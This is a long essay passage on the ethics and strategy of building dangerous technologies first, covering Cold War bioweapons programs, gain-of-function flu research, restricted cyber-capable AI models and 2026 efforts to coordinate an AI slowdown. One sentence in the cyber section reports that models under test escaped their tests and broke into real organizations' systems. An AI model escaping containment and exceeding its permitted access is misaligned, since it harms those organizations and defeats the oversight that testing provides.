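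A leader could also use its advantage to make its rival safer. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing this. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviets about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing such knowledge lowers the expected loss from a Chinese superintelligence as well as an American one, and the United States can do it without slowing down. Some of this knowledge might also help China build more capable systems, as training on human feedback helped OpenAI do, so the United States would have to choose carefully what to share.

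## Building a dangerous capability in order to defend against it

Some builders say they must make the dangerous thing because they can't otherwise learn to detect, treat or block it, and they don't claim to need a lead over anyone. A vaccine developer may want the strain that an enemy has made, and a software company may want to know what an attacker's best tool would find in its code.

In this version of the argument, the rival is an attacker who may already have the weapon, and the builder doesn't have to finish first. But the builder must prove three things in addition to the five premises. The defense must require the real capability, because otherwise a harmless substitute or ordinary research would be enough. It must be ready before the attack. And its benefits must outweigh the risk that the work causes harm through an accident, a theft or another country mistaking it for a weapons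 program.

A simple rule combines these requirements. Let a be the chance of an attack, t the chance that the defense is ready in time, and g the share of the damage it would prevent beyond what safer research could. Let d be the chance that our own work leads to an equally large disaster. Building is worthwhile only if

a × t × g > d

Even a fairly likely attack can justify only a small risk. Suppose a is 10%, t is 50% and g is 20%. Their product is 1%, so the work is justified only if its chance of causing such a disaster is below 1%.

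### Nixon's exception for defensive research

The United States began making biological weapons during the Second World War, partly because it feared German ones. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon gave up the American weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. According to *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), the aim was to keep germ weapons, a cheap substitute for nuclear ones, from spreading to more countries. America's own nuclear weapons still allowed it to threaten devastating retaliation.

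Nixon kept the defensive program. The memorandum that carried out his decision limited American work to defensive purposes such as immunization, but allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defense required it. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of these weapons, notes in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that, according to the study behind the decision, even a purely defensive program would need some offensive research.

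The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, has a similar exception. It bans germs and toxins in kinds or amounts that can't be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A 1969 British draft would also have banned research aimed at producing such weapons, and an earlier British paper had proposed opening suspicious research to international investigators. American and Soviet diplomats left the word "research" out of the final text. The convention does not define defensive work or provide for inspections.

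In 1970, Leitenberg tried to work out how an outsider could tell offensive research from defensive research. He concluded that it was perhaps possible, but that the answer depended largely on what the outsider already knew or suspected about the country's whole program. As he admits, this is circular, because inspectors will interpret the same project as vaccine research or preparation for an attack depending on whether they already trust the country.

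Much biodefense work does not require building a dangerous capability. *United States biodefense international law and the problem of intent* lists detectors, filters, decontamination and the training of emergency workers as clearly benign. "Threat assessment" is more troubling because a government makes or imitates a weapon to find out what it could do. In December 1975 the White House issued guidelines that allowed studies of American vulnerability. In *Biological Threat Assessment*, Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, points out that the guidelines did not authorize the creation of new pathogens or new ways of turning pathogens into weapons.

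### The secret Soviet program

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it for nearly two decades, running the largest biological weapons program any country has ever had. The program used five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Ken Alibek, who was second in command of the main civilian organization before he defected in 1992, told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees (Alibek 1999, *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*).

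Soviet officials said they believed the Americans were cheating too. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the program, think this false belief may have led to a massive expansion of anthrax production. Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he shared the belief until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons program.

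In the late 1960s, the United States ran a covert disinformation campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons program. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" and say it may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed. The campaign gave the Soviets more reason to doubt Nixon when he renounced biological weapons.

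But sincere fear probably wasn't the only motive. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to expand the program to between 1969 and 1971 and gives much of the credit to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov. Soviet biology was far behind because the government had for decades suppressed genetics in favor of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

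Zilinskas infers that Ovchinnikov won that support by arguing that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to make new weapons. No document confirms this. The records are still closed, and the defector who described Ovchinnikov's memorandum had only heard about it from friends. If Zilinskas is right, Ovchinnikov used an imagined American program to get funds for his own field, and officials who already distrusted the Americans had little reason to check. The current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute still describes that campaign as work on the country's "biosecurity".

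This history partly supports the case for building, since the United States set an example and signed a treaty, and its main rival built the weapon anyway. But it is hard to see what an American germ arsenal would have added to the nuclear one, and the Soviets never used their germ weapons against the United States. The Soviet program did kill more than 60 of the country's own citizens in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk.

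The secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons program is a better argument for defensive research than for building matching weapons. American intelligence about the program was poor throughout the 1970s, and outsiders learned its full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. A country that doesn't know what weapons its enemy has made may want to run experiments to learn what it could face.

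### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

In the late 1990s, the United States began building dangerous capabilities to defend against them. On 4 September 2001, Miller and colleagues revealed three secret projects in The New York Times.

| Project | Agency | What it made or planned | What it wanted to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | CIA | A partial copy of a small Soviet germ bomb | How well the bomb would spread germs |
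| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | A small germ factory built from equipment on open sale | How easily a terrorist or hostile state could build one |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | A modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported | Whether the American vaccine worked against it |

Project Jefferson had the strongest case for needing the actual strain, since nobody can be sure that a vaccine works against a strain without testing it on that strain. Even so, the Americans had first tried to get a sample from Russia, which repeatedly promised one and never sent it. The CIA had hesitated to make the strain because it had no specific report of anyone turning it into a weapon. When the newspaper published its story, the Pentagon had taken over the plan but had not yet made the strain.

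Bacchus, by contrast, answered the question using only harmless substitutes for dangerous germs, which it produced in a factory in the Nevada desert. According to Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, the project also seems to have looked for signs that could give away a small factory. Knowing those signs is more useful to a defender than to an attacker.

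Clear Vision was the most disputed project. The CIA had reports that at least one country was trying to buy the Soviet bombs. The agency could not find one to buy, so it built a copy without a fuse, which a contractor tested with harmless material. White House staff learned of the project only after it had begun. Several departments reviewed and approved it. When officials discussed it again after the tests, one of them said, "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb", and the group could not agree.

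### Whether the projects were legal

The disagreement over Clear Vision concerned how two clauses of the convention differ. The clause on germs allows them for protective purposes, while the clause on hardware bans weapons and delivery systems designed to use germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Tucker reports that critics considered the hardware ban unconditional. They thought the drafters meant to stop a country from collecting every part of a weapon while claiming the work was defensive.

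Government lawyers replied that the CIA's intent was defensive, and a Pentagon spokeswoman said that the United States had complied with the convention "in all instances", according to USINFO (2001). The words "for hostile purposes" give their argument some support, because the CIA did not build its copy to attack anyone. Critics can answer that the Soviet designers did have a hostile purpose, and that the copy has the same design. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the American arms control agency, called the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, thought the research "foolish, but not illegal".

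Leonard objected to the secrecy. He said openness is important evidence that a country is acting with a "clean heart". The United States had left the projects out of the yearly declarations that members of the convention make to reassure one another, though it had held up its own declarations as a model. Tucker thinks that if Iran had done the same work in secret, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of a violation. This comparison is a good test for any defensive program, because if we would treat a rival's identical project as a threat, we should expect the rival to see ours the same way.

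Secrecy may also have made an agreement harder to reach. In the summer of 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol, intended to help detect biological weapons, that would have made members declare certain defensive sites and open them to inspectors. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to protect secret biodefense research was a significant reason, although the Pentagon denied any connection.

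### Misreading and theft

Tucker warns that work of this kind could start a biological arms race through the security dilemma, with each country copying what it fears the others are doing. There is little evidence of this from 2001. Brugger found little international reaction, though a European official said the disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefense. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the story, so nobody can know how governments would have reacted without them.

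Some suspicion didn't depend on the disclosures. A Chinese foreign ministry official had said in April 2001 that defensive research "can easily be offensive", and Leitenberg thinks Chinese officials believed the United States had never stopped its offensive program. Outsiders can also misread innocent work. In June 2001 a German campaign group accused the German army of making a germ resistant to antibiotics. The strain had come from a Swedish laboratory with the resistance already added as a routine research tool.

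The danger of theft turned out to be real. In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The anthrax appears to have come from an American biodefense laboratory, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Tucker had argued that trusted insiders were a greater danger than burglars, because a scientist can carry a culture out of a building in a small vial.

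After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, annual federal spending on civilian biodefense rose from $414 million to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005, and thousands more scientists began working with dangerous germs. The government's own defensive work had probably made the letters possible, and its response increased the chance of another such disaster, which is d in the rule above. Most of the money may still have been well spent, since much of it could go to things that can't be turned into weapons. But a government will underestimate the risk if it counts only attacks by outsiders.

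Information can also get out, sometimes because officials release it. In the 1970s the United States declassified many documents from its old weapons program, and the Soviets apparently used them. One Soviet germ bomb closely resembled an American design from those papers. The government moved to reclassify many of the documents in 2001, but it could not recall the copies it had distributed.

### Research that makes pathogens more transmissible

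Civilian scientists have had a similar dispute about flu. In 2011 it emerged that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. An American advisory board asked journals to withhold important details but then changed its mind, and both teams' papers appeared in 2012.

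Defenders of the research pointed out that it had shown this kind of bird flu could spread easily among mammals, which some experts had doubted. They added that health officials had learned from the results which changes to look for in wild viruses, and so which strains might deserve a vaccine before they reached people.

Critics accepted that the experiments had produced knowledge but doubted that it was worth the risk. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued that researchers could gain more useful knowledge, more safely, by studying viruses already in circulation or parts of viruses that cannot cause infection. They also doubted that a list of warning mutations would help surveillance much, because the same mutation can have different effects in different strains. Health agencies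 also examine few wild viruses, often after a long delay, so a dangerous one could already be spreading before anyone identified it.

The two sides' estimates of the danger were very far apart. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, a pandemic would start less than once in a billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on the record of infections in secure laboratories, while Fouchier lowered his estimate for each extra layer of protection in his laboratory. The record seems the safer guide, because accidents often happen when several precautions fail for the same reason, but it covers many kinds of laboratory, including some less careful than his.

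When d is this uncertain, it makes more sense to ask first whether safer research would be enough, because the answer doesn't depend on d. The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, and lifted the pause in December 2017 with a new system of review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension until the government had a stricter policy.

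### Giving cyber models to defenders first

AI companies now make the defensive argument about models that can find and exploit software flaws. Attackers and defenders can both use this skill, so a company that builds such a model can give it to defenders before attackers have anything as good.

The argument works better for software than for germs. Defenders can't find unknown flaws without a capability that attackers could also use. Once a program's owner has fixed a flaw and its users have installed the fix, attackers can't use that flaw against them, however good their tools become. A vaccine takes much longer to make than a software fix, and people have to agree to take it. But older AI models and ordinary testing also find software flaws, so g, the benefit beyond what safer work could achieve, comes only from fixing flaws that can't be found without the dangerous model.

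Anthropic tried this approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to a group of large technology companies and organizations that maintain widely used software. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The software's owners had not yet fixed the great majority of these flaws when Anthropic made the announcement. The count was Anthropic's own, and the company had a commercial interest in a high number, but the flaws that other organizations confirmed and fixed are stronger evidence of the model's ability.

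OpenAI restricted one capability of a model rather than the whole model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework. It began releasing Astra in early September, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen that access gradually. This approach brings in revenue from ordinary customers while defenders work, but it relies on the refusals withstanding attempts to get around them.

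How much these restrictions achieve depends on how long defenders have. Astra arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for the cyber skills of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by the same amount, attackers could have expected to get similar capabilities between August and November 2026.

If defenders fixed half of the remaining flaws every two months, a quarter would be left after four months and about 9% after seven. That rate is an average, and some systems are fixed much faster than others. A browser can update itself overnight, while a hospital may run old equipment whose maker no longer exists. Attackers need only one flaw that still works, and they can use a published fix to find the flaw on machines that haven't installed it.

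The head start also depends on the company's security. A thief who copied a restricted model could use it without the refusals while most of the flaws it could find were still open. Even testing has proved dangerous, since in 2026 some models that companies were testing for cyber skills got out of the tests and broke into real organizations' systems. These accidents happened during work meant to measure the danger, so they belong in d, just as the escape of a germ from a vaccine laboratory would.

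Choosing which defenders get access first may also prompt other countries to build their own models. American companies make that choice, and a foreign government that is left out can't tell whether the United States is using the model to repair its own networks or to prepare attacks on others. Companies could reduce this fear without sharing the model by promptly reporting flaws to the owners of affected software in every country. That would also protect their own customers, who often run the same software.

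## Whether rivals could stop together

Nobody would need to build a dangerous technology first, or build it to prepare a defense, if every rival agreed to leave it alone. The no-alternative premise assumes that no such agreement would protect us as well as building does. People usually defend it by saying that the technology can't be stopped, which can mean three different things:

1. If one party stopped, the others would carry on.
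2. The parties could never all agree to stop.
3. They might agree, but nobody could check that they had complied, or the agreement would soon collapse.

The first claim is often true. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* reports that Anthropic warned in June 2026 that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. But this is not evidence for the other two claims. A fishing boat that stays in harbor won't save the fish, because other boats will catch them, so fleets agree on quotas. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt are in the same position.

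Dario Amodei blurs this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build it first. That objection applies only to a pause those states don't join. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei might still say no, because he also thinks AI will bring great benefits and careful companies can build it safely. Those are reasons not to want a joint pause, but they don't show that rivals couldn't agree to one.

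Even the first claim may be too strong for the United States. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American limits would also slow Chinese companies that learn from American models. mtslive's *America First* adds that people who say a global agreement is necessary assume China could otherwise overtake the United States. If they are right, the United States could slow down for a while without any agreement.

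### The nuclear record

The first attempt to stop a nuclear arms race failed. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The American officials and scientists who drafted the original version thought inspection alone would fail, because a country can use much of the same material and equipment for power or for bombs. Baruch added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

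Under the American plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls later. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

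The Baruch Plan's failure is weaker evidence for the second claim than it seems. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and he might have refused any plan. But the United States and the Soviet Union later signed treaties limiting nuclear tests in 1963 and missiles in 1972.

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. There were four at the time, and there are nine now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa also built six bombs but dismantled them. About 25 states are thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, so most of them ended up without any.

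Historians give several reasons for the gap. Many countries that could have built a bomb never much wanted one. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, nearly every country without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. Suppliers also restricted sales of sensitive equipment. It is hard to say how much each contributed, and a country with no interest in a bomb gave up little by signing the treaty. Kennedy's figure was a warning about what could happen "unless we are successful", so the later treaties may be part of the reason it was wrong.

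The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly stopped countries that had no bomb, while the leaders kept theirs and built many more. An AI agreement would have to restrain the leaders, which seriously limits the record's value as a guide. The best precedent for restraining leaders is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles and destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. It was in force for 31 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Even a much shorter delay in AI could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer.

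### What inspectors can see

Verification is easiest when outsiders can see an activity and it has no innocent use. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were harder to detect. Seismologists could detect large underground explosions but could not always tell small ones from earthquakes. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviets offered two or three.

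| Activity | Visible from outside? | Separate from civilian use? | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests above ground | Yes | Mostly | A ban in 1963 |
| Small underground tests | Not reliably in 1963 | Mostly | No limit in 1963 |
| Missile launchers | Yes, by satellite | Yes | A cap in 1972 |
| Warheads inside a missile | No | Yes | No cap in 1972 |
| Uranium enrichment | Partly | No, since it also makes reactor fuel | Inspections |
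| Germ research | No | No | A ban on weapons in 1972, without inspections, which the Soviets broke |
| Large AI training runs | The building, but not the computing | No, since the same chips serve customers | Nothing |

A government would struggle to hide a large AI training site because it needs big buildings, a lot of electricity and scarce chips. In this respect, AI training resembles uranium enrichment more than germ research. But as The New Indian Express says, a data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei has suggested a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, modeled on the missile agreements of the 1970s. Satellites could count missile launchers, but no existing instrument can measure self-improvement from a distance.

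Inspectors would therefore have to work inside AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have, and says this is the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The 1987 missile treaty is a precedent between enemies, because each side stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Evaluators inside an AI company would see much more than those inspectors did, including trade secrets. thezvi says the companies' own evaluators haven't received the full access that was promised, partly for this reason. American and Chinese companies would be even warier of each other's inspectors.

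*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explores a less intrusive approach, in which the chips themselves could prove or enforce compliance. But any method based on chips or data centers will work less well if better algorithms let people train dangerous models on much less hardware.

Imperfect verification can still work if it catches cheaters before they gain much. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of noticing a secret training run. They would have a 93% chance of catching a year-long run, a 74% chance of catching a six-month run, and only a 36% chance of catching a two-month run. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a cheater may need less time to get far ahead. An agreement that inspectors could enforce today might then be impossible to enforce in a few years, which is a reason to start early.

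### "We will stop if they do"

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 discussion of AI systems that could design their own successors, concludes that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as quoted in Lawfare. For a pause to be meaningful, several well-funded labs in several countries would have to agree to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check on the others, according to the conditions quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*.

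If every company makes such a promise, they can all keep it either by stopping together or by carrying on, because the promise doesn't say who goes first. Suppose there are five companies. One will stop by itself, a second will stop once one has, a third once two have, and so on, so all five stop. But if the first company also waits for one other to stop, none of them will, even though only one company has changed its mind and all five would still like to stop together. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of chain in 1978.

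A treaty can bind rivals at the same time by setting a condition and a date for taking effect, but too strict a condition can keep it from taking effect at all. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries, and took effect in under two years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it is still not in force because several have refused. Similarly, a company that will pause only if every serious rival does gives each rival a veto over the pause. A looser condition lets a treaty start without some countries. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built bombs.

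The parties also need common knowledge, meaning each knows what the others want, knows that the others know it, and so on. Earlier in 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against government pressure to loosen limits on military AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they said the government was dividing the companies by making each fear the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

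### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July, a much larger group made a joint request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter would help establish common knowledge.

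Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that the letter asked for the means to slow down but did not call for slowing down yet. This made the letter easier to sign. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Anthropic welcomed the letter. OpenAI said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

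Amodei went further on 12 September in "We Must Pace the Frontier", which said that companies must slow down now and set out three steps: placing evaluators inside each company, agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.

Sam Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Musk proposed no policy. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay, according to ETV Bharat.

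President Trump rejected the idea. Within three days he had called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and said "whoever wins AI, wins". His refusal also made it harder for the companies to act without him, because Amodei's second step needs government help. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

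The New Indian Express also describes a two-player model of the race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that helps explain why such statements matter. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader may pause while the other sprints to catch up. A government that believes winning is everything leaves the least room for agreement. In the model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the trailing player from sprinting, but cutting its supply of chips does not. The newspaper complains that Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing accident information with Beijing.

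China had its own reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wanted the United States to protect its lead while slowing down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Even so, when Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and hold further talks on advanced AI. The hotline doesn't limit AI training, but it could give each government better evidence of what can go wrong.

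On 29 September, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls, and a board committee reviewing them, by the end of January 2027. These steps would make a later agreement easier to check, but they don't limit how fast a company may improve its models.

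Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, asked Congress for such limits. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed capping how much smarter than humans AI may become and raising the cap as safety methods improve (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). They suggested measuring a model's intelligence partly by how well it predicts text. Pachocki conceded that labs calculate that score differently, which makes it hard to compare across companies. According to UA.News, OpenAI didn't say what should happen to a company that broke the cap.

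### Whether the companies mean it

A conditional promise costs a company little if the condition is unlikely to be met. Suppose a pause would cost a company $20 billion, and its managers privately see a 1% chance that every rival will agree to one. The promise then costs the company $200 million on average, or less if it would break the promise, and it gets good publicity immediately. So a company that never wanted to stop would make the same promise as one that did.

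The timing has also made people suspicious. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a week before its June offer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called that offer "a pledge that never has to be kept". It also criticized the six-week delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and Anthropic's products kept appearing on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

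What companies do without waiting for rivals is better evidence of sincerity. In October, Anthropic disclosed in its listing documents a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that something changed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. However, smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

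Self-interest can make the labs' offers to slow down more believable. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down would help the labs because each new model costs far more than the last. A company that would save billions in a joint slowdown has a good reason to keep its promise. Self-interest may also explain why Jensen Huang opposes a slowdown, since it could mean fewer orders for chips from his company, Nvidia.

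A company can sincerely want a slowdown and still want rules that hurt its smaller competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic of wanting such rules in 2025. Amodei says his proposed law should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide where the cutoff is. Their decision would determine whether start-ups and the makers of open-weight models have to slow down too.

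## Whether being replaceable excuses those who take part

Until rivals reach an agreement, anyone asked to work on a dangerous technology can say that refusing alone would change nothing, because the project will go ahead and someone else will take the job. Even if this is true, most people feel that it doesn't settle whether to accept, but the reason is surprisingly hard to explain.

### Why the excuse is hard to refute

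Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he turned it down.

Glover first points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could use the same excuse as the scientist, since somebody else will always be willing to do the job. An excuse that covers torturers must have something wrong with it. Yet it is hard for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, to refute, because they seem to have nothing to object to if the results are the same whether or not the scientist takes the job.

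People often reply, "What if everyone did that?" The philosopher David Lyons objected that anyone asking this must describe the act fully, including anything that affects its results. Here, the scientist is developing weapons when an equally qualified person would otherwise do the same work. If everyone in exactly that situation took the job, no single acceptance would make the results any worse, so asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about him alone.

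Some of Lyons's critics tried to limit how much of other people's behavior an act's description may include. Glover replies that ignoring what others will do can be disastrous. A country in a nuclear standoff might disarm because everyone would be safer if all countries did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that did. Asking what would happen if everyone refused gives rivals a good reason to seek an agreement, but little reason to act as though they already had one.

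### Small contributions are a different case

Replaceability is easily confused with the claim that one person's share is too small to matter, which is the subject of Glover's best-known example. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so the villagers again lose their whole lunch. But no villager would notice the loss of a single bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

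Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which comes to one lunch. This is convincing, but it doesn't answer the scientist who says someone else would do the work. If one bandit had stayed at home, every villager would have kept a bean, but not if another bandit had taken his place. An AI researcher who says "I am only one of thousands" therefore has a worse excuse than one who says "they would hire someone just like me tomorrow".

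### What else changes when someone takes the job

Glover thinks the best reply is usually to look for other effects of the scientist's choice. If the scientist turns down the job, he might do useful research elsewhere that his replacement might not have done. Taking the job would make the work a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. If he refuses on principle, he makes it a little less respectable to them, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

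The job may also change him. If he accepted it, planning to work as slowly as he could without being fired, he would have to deceive his colleagues every day. Glover doubts that people can easily keep such a habit out of the rest of their lives.

Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. Similarly, one scientist's refusal might make it easier for the next to refuse. But nobody can say in advance how many refusals it takes to start a spiral or how fast it will grow.

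Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough. The scientist may be too obscure for anyone to notice what he does, and he may have a large family to support and little chance of finding other work.

### George the chemist

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams imagines George, a new PhD in chemistry who is in poor health and can't find a job. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. When George says he opposes chemical warfare, the older man replies that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

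Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much they increase or reduce well-being, should tell George to take the job and find the answer obvious. Williams objects that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connects this idea with integrity. If George must drop his convictions whenever someone else's plans make that useful, they hardly guide his life.

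Williams also doubts that a utilitarian can use side effects to justify George's refusing the job. George's decision is too private to set an example, and other chemists have probably already made up their minds. If George feels guilty only because he mistakenly thinks he has done wrong, a utilitarian can't consistently give his guilt much weight. The point about example is strong for George but weak for a famous scientist, and Glover himself says that someone like Bertrand Russell could make an enormous difference. The point about guilt doesn't address the worry about daily deceit, which could damage George whether or not his guilt was rational.

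Glover discusses Williams's objection together with what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a passage in Solzhenitsyn's *Nobel Lecture* (1972). Solzhenitsyn said that a simple, brave person can refuse to take part in lies. The lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Someone who holds this principle can still judge acts partly by their results, but he refuses to bring about a bad result himself, even if it will happen anyway.

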